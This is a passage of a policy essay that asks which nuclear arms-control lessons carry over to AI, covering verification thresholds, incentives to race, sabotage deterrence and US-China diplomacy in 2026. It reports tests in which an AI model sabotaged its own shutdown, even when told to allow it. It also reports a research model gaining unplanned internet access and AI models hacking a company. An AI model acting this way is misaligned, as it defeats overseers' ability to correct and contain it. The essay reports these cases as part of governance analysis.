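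The table may exaggerate the speed of change for small sites. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many efficiency gains appear mainly in large training runs. Over a decade, efficiency rose roughly 3,360-fold at large scale, or a little more than twofold a year, but perhaps only 20-fold for tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred million times bigger than those tiny runs, so their smaller gain offers only limited reassurance. Newer chips also do more work than an H100, so a hidden site that used them would be smaller still.

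Governments could respond by lowering the threshold. One proposal already calls for monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. But satellites cannot find sites that small, so inspectors would have to rely on tracking chips from the factory, which would not help them find chips that had already disappeared.

Another response is to restrict research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could check training on monitored computers for forbidden methods. Restrictions on research would probably be harder to enforce than limits on chips. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite heavy security, and an idea for training a model can be much shorter than a bomb design. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would matter much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

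How serious the objection is depends on what governments want the threshold to do. The computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the most advanced projects have become easier to see even as older capabilities became cheaper. A rule requiring developers to declare the largest runs could therefore remain useful for some time, although Daley notes that models can also gain abilities by using more computing after training.

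A permanent ban on a particular capability would be much harder to maintain. Going by the figures in the table, hidden sites with 100 chips could reach that capability one to four years after the largest developers did. Nuclear controls also mostly delayed weapons programmes, but Libya and North Korea spent decades on theirs.

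## Which political conditions and steps carry over to AI

Monitoring is of little use unless governments want limits. Daley notes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Nuclear rivals developed that interest slowly and only for some weapons. The conditions that helped them are only partly present for AI.

### What made governments want nuclear limits

Rough parity mattered most for caps on strategic forces. In 1960 the United States had more than nine in ten of the world's warheads, and the superpowers agreed to cap missile launchers only in 1972, after the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in launchers. They had already agreed to the hotline and the atmospheric test ban in 1963, and to the NPT in 1968, a year after the American stockpile peaked at almost four times the Soviet one. By then each country could already do terrible damage to the other, so mutual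 vulnerability came well before parity.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China trails the United States in leading AI models and in the hardware to run them. Neither country has an AI equivalent of missile submarines, which guarantee that even the weaker side can retaliate.

Fear also helped nuclear arms control. Röhrlich observes that AI has had no event like Hiroshima, but thinks it too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A forecast by US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara probably mattered too. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, he expected that eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, and that its cost might then fall by a factor of two to five. Serious talks on the NPT began in 1965.

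Forecasts about AI are plentiful. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments for shared rules. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

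Leaders must also be able to deliver what they promise. Kennedy and Khrushchev controlled their own weapons, but private companies build the leading AI models, so a president would have to bind those companies by law or persuade them to comply. Trump's dislike of regulation does not rule this out. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the years around the Baruch Plan, concludes that support from people who think mainly in terms of national power may be crucial. A later example is Reagan, who put new missiles in Europe before he signed the INF Treaty.

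### When a lead might last

The largest difference from the nuclear case is how much the leader could gain. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, while AI has no obvious point at which more stops helping. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would speed up all later military research. Its owner might learn to find every submarine and mobile missile, or to stop a retaliatory strike. A government that expected this would see accepting limits as giving up a chance at lasting victory.

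A simple calculation shows how parity, the durability of a lead and fear of disaster fit together. Suppose the alternative to racing is an agreement that both sides keep, with a value of zero. The leader prefers the agreement if

c × D > (1 − c) × [q × W − (1 − q) × L]

Here c is the chance that the race causes a catastrophe for everyone, and D is the harm the catastrophe would do. For the leader, q is the chance of winning, W is the gain from winning, and L is the loss if the rival wins. The table uses invented numbers, with D set at 1,000.

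| Leader's situation | q | W and L | Leader prefers limits if c is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lead, lasting prize | 80% | 100 | 5.7% |
| Narrow lead, lasting prize | 55% | 100 | 1.0% |
| Large lead, but the rival soon catches up | 80% | 10 | 0.6% |

The side that is behind prefers limits no matter how small the risk of catastrophe is. But both sides can overestimate their chances. If each thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, both will refuse limits unless they think the race carries at least about a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. A side that is ahead and expects cheating will have to see an even higher risk before it accepts limits.

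Whether an AI lead would last is unknown. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Hatz cites Toby Ord (2022), who studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even with the project's level of security, key AI ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. But AI that does AI research could widen a lead. If a country is six months ahead and its AI doubles its pace of progress, after a year it will be 18 months ahead, measured at the rival's unchanged pace. Even then, the country would have to overcome its rival's nuclear weapons to dominate it. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, presents differing views on whether such AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands.

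Daley suggests a weaker bargain for this uncertain situation. Each side would warn the other about large training runs, but neither would have to stop. This could appeal to both sides if neither expects a small lead to become a monopoly, and if each would lose more from being surprised than it would gain from secrecy. The side in the lead would refuse even this bargain if it were confident of lasting dominance.

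A narrower gap between rivals would make an agreement easier to reach, but it would also make failing to reach one more dangerous. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's (2022) model of technology races, as Hatz describes it, closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous.

### Fairness, secrecy and timing

The 43 works Hatz reviewed cover international strategy, international institutions, safety rules within countries, and early attempts to control a new technology. Hatz finds that researchers use nuclear history to describe rivalry more precisely, to learn what will not work, and to get ambitious ideas considered. None of these uses requires AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons, which is a fair answer to critics who dismiss the comparison because the technologies differ. But a government cannot tell from this whether a particular nuclear measure would work for AI.

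One of the clearer lessons is that fairness matters. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals will take the same view of AI proposals that preserve one country's lead. This is already happening. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week.

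The head of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models, gave the council a practical example of this complaint. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer. When his staff tried to use closed American models to defend it, the safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead.

Zaidi and Dafoe expect secrecy to play a large and perhaps harmful part in governing powerful technologies. They argue that secrecy makes governments deliberate badly and damages the trust that cooperation needs. AI adds another difficulty, because a government can warn its rival only if the company involved has told it what happened.

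Researchers draw conflicting lessons about timing. Zaidi and Dafoe show that between 1944 and 1951 officials seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive, which is a reason to prepare plans early. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" means. Both could be right if governments start with measures that do not depend on parity.

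### Restraint before the danger is built in

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that governments and companies should agree on restraint before a technology takes a military form or becomes hard to restrict. Once a company releases a model, or nuclear planners come to rely on one, far fewer choices remain. SALT I shows the danger of delay, because it came too late to limit multiple-warhead missiles.

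In April 2026 Shaw and colleagues' institute held a meeting in California of more than 100 experts from governments, AI companies and universities. The organisers published seven principles, including that humans must keep meaningful control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that AI developers must help govern risks in advance. Several leading AI companies and some governments have endorsed continuing the process, which could move faster than the NPT's review conferences, where negotiators removed all mention of AI from the 2026 draft.

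However, a principle such as "AI must protect human survival" is not binding and does not specify which models a company should withhold. Shaw and colleagues also acknowledge that many companies and investors do not yet consider nuclear and biological restraint their job. The process looks most useful as preparation for binding limits, like the seismologists' work before the test ban.

### The case for refusing

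Dodge and Hochberg think any AI agreement with China would be a mistake. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to it while the Chinese Communist Party let its own companies cheat, and that China, being behind, would gain from slowing the leader. They also argue that inspectors would have nothing suitable to count, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any visible change. They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise, and move as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs could last five to ten years.

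This conclusion follows if the lead is durable and China would certainly cheat. But their evidence of smuggling through Singapore, and of at least 11 Chinese organisations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services, also counts against their alternative. Officials who cannot track chips well enough for a treaty will also have trouble denying them to China.

Moving faster also doesn't reduce the risk of accidents at home. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They treat these results as a reason to control the spread of advanced AI, but they are also a reason for the leader to worry about its own models.

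### Other models for governing AI

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn raise a different objection to the nuclear comparison in AI Frontiers. They argue that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful gradually. They would build on bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. They accept that superintelligence might be an exception, but consider it unproven.

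Vermeer argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) that a nuclear-style system may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide. Horowitz and Kahn are probably right about most AI, while the nuclear model fits the few largest projects better. As training gets cheaper, a given capability will move from the first group to the second, so a nuclear-style rule might suit it for only a few years.

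### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage rather than on an agreement. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country dominance, first by secretly degrading its training runs, then by cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want governments to state in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and be open about what happens inside them.

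Threatening sabotage is appealing because weaker countries would not have to trust the leader. In the calculation above, a threat that cut the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 55 percent would make limits attractive at a 1 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 5.7 percent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that governments may end up relying on such threats by default, but that this is stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's projects.

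That condition may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow both sides, but warns that if developers learn to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, the threat of missiles will be the only deterrent left. The trigger is also much less clear than in nuclear deterrence, because a dangerous training run looks like ordinary computing, while a nuclear attack is unmistakable once the weapons explode. A government could therefore bomb a data centre by mistake. Attacks may also push projects into secrecy, where this kind of deterrence works worst. After Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger programme in secret.

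### The diplomacy of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI earlier in 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Other governments and at least one company have taken their own steps.

| Step | Nearest nuclear precedent | Where the likeness ends |
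|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese incident channel | The 1963 hotline and the 1971 promise to report accidents | No public definition of an incident |
| US-Chinese understanding on military AI | Joint statements that nobody can win a nuclear war | It concerns how armies make decisions, which outsiders can't see |
| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | The NPT | No text, inspectors or joint American and Chinese draft |
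| China's 29-country AI organisation | Eisenhower's offer to share nuclear technology | China pitches it as a way to share AI, while the IAEA also inspects |
| OpenAI's training pause | Fail-safe reviews and the 1991 pledges | It lasted 11 days, and a company made the decision |

The incident channel is the closest match. Like the hotline, it limits nothing and needs no inspectors, so the country that is ahead can accept it without giving up its lead. But it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The 1971 agreement was more specific about which events each side had to report. A list for AI might start with a stolen model or one that has escaped its developer's control. China's record of leaving American calls unanswered is another reason for caution.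 However, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The summit in Shenzhen that November produced less. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary describes an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation within seconds would arguably satisfy the understanding.

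Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to win support for the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office said in November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. This mix of restraint and benefits resembles the NPT's bargain, but the United States and the Soviet Union wanted the NPT enough to press their own allies to accept it. At Shenzhen, Trump was still warning that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

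OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During the pause, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. Bush's 1991 pledge drew a Soviet reply within eight days, but a company's pause can be worthwhile even if competitors don't respond, because fixing a fault in how a developer contains its own models makes everyone safer, much as a nuclear state's fail-safe review does.

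### Agreements that take years

Negotiating the comprehensive test ban took two years and eight months. If the computing needed for a given AI capability falls tenfold a year, it would fall about 460-fold over that period, and even at threefold a year it would fall 19-fold. A computing limit that made sense when the talks opened would be badly out of date by the signing. The hotline talks took six weeks, and in that time the computing needed would fall by only about a quarter at the faster rate.

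Speed therefore favours measures that do not depend on a technical threshold. The American Treasury secretary pressed for the incident channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the September summit, and the White House announced it within a week. The governments could move that quickly partly because they left the hard questions unresolved.

Preparation can shorten the time it takes to reach an agreement. Thomas Schelling suggested a direct line between Washington and Moscow four years before the Cuban missile crisis made both governments want one. Technical experts could similarly work out now which AI incidents are worth reporting and which training runs are worth declaring. The thresholds for reporting and declaring would need regular updating, but governments would have a draft to start from if a serious accident made them willing to agree.
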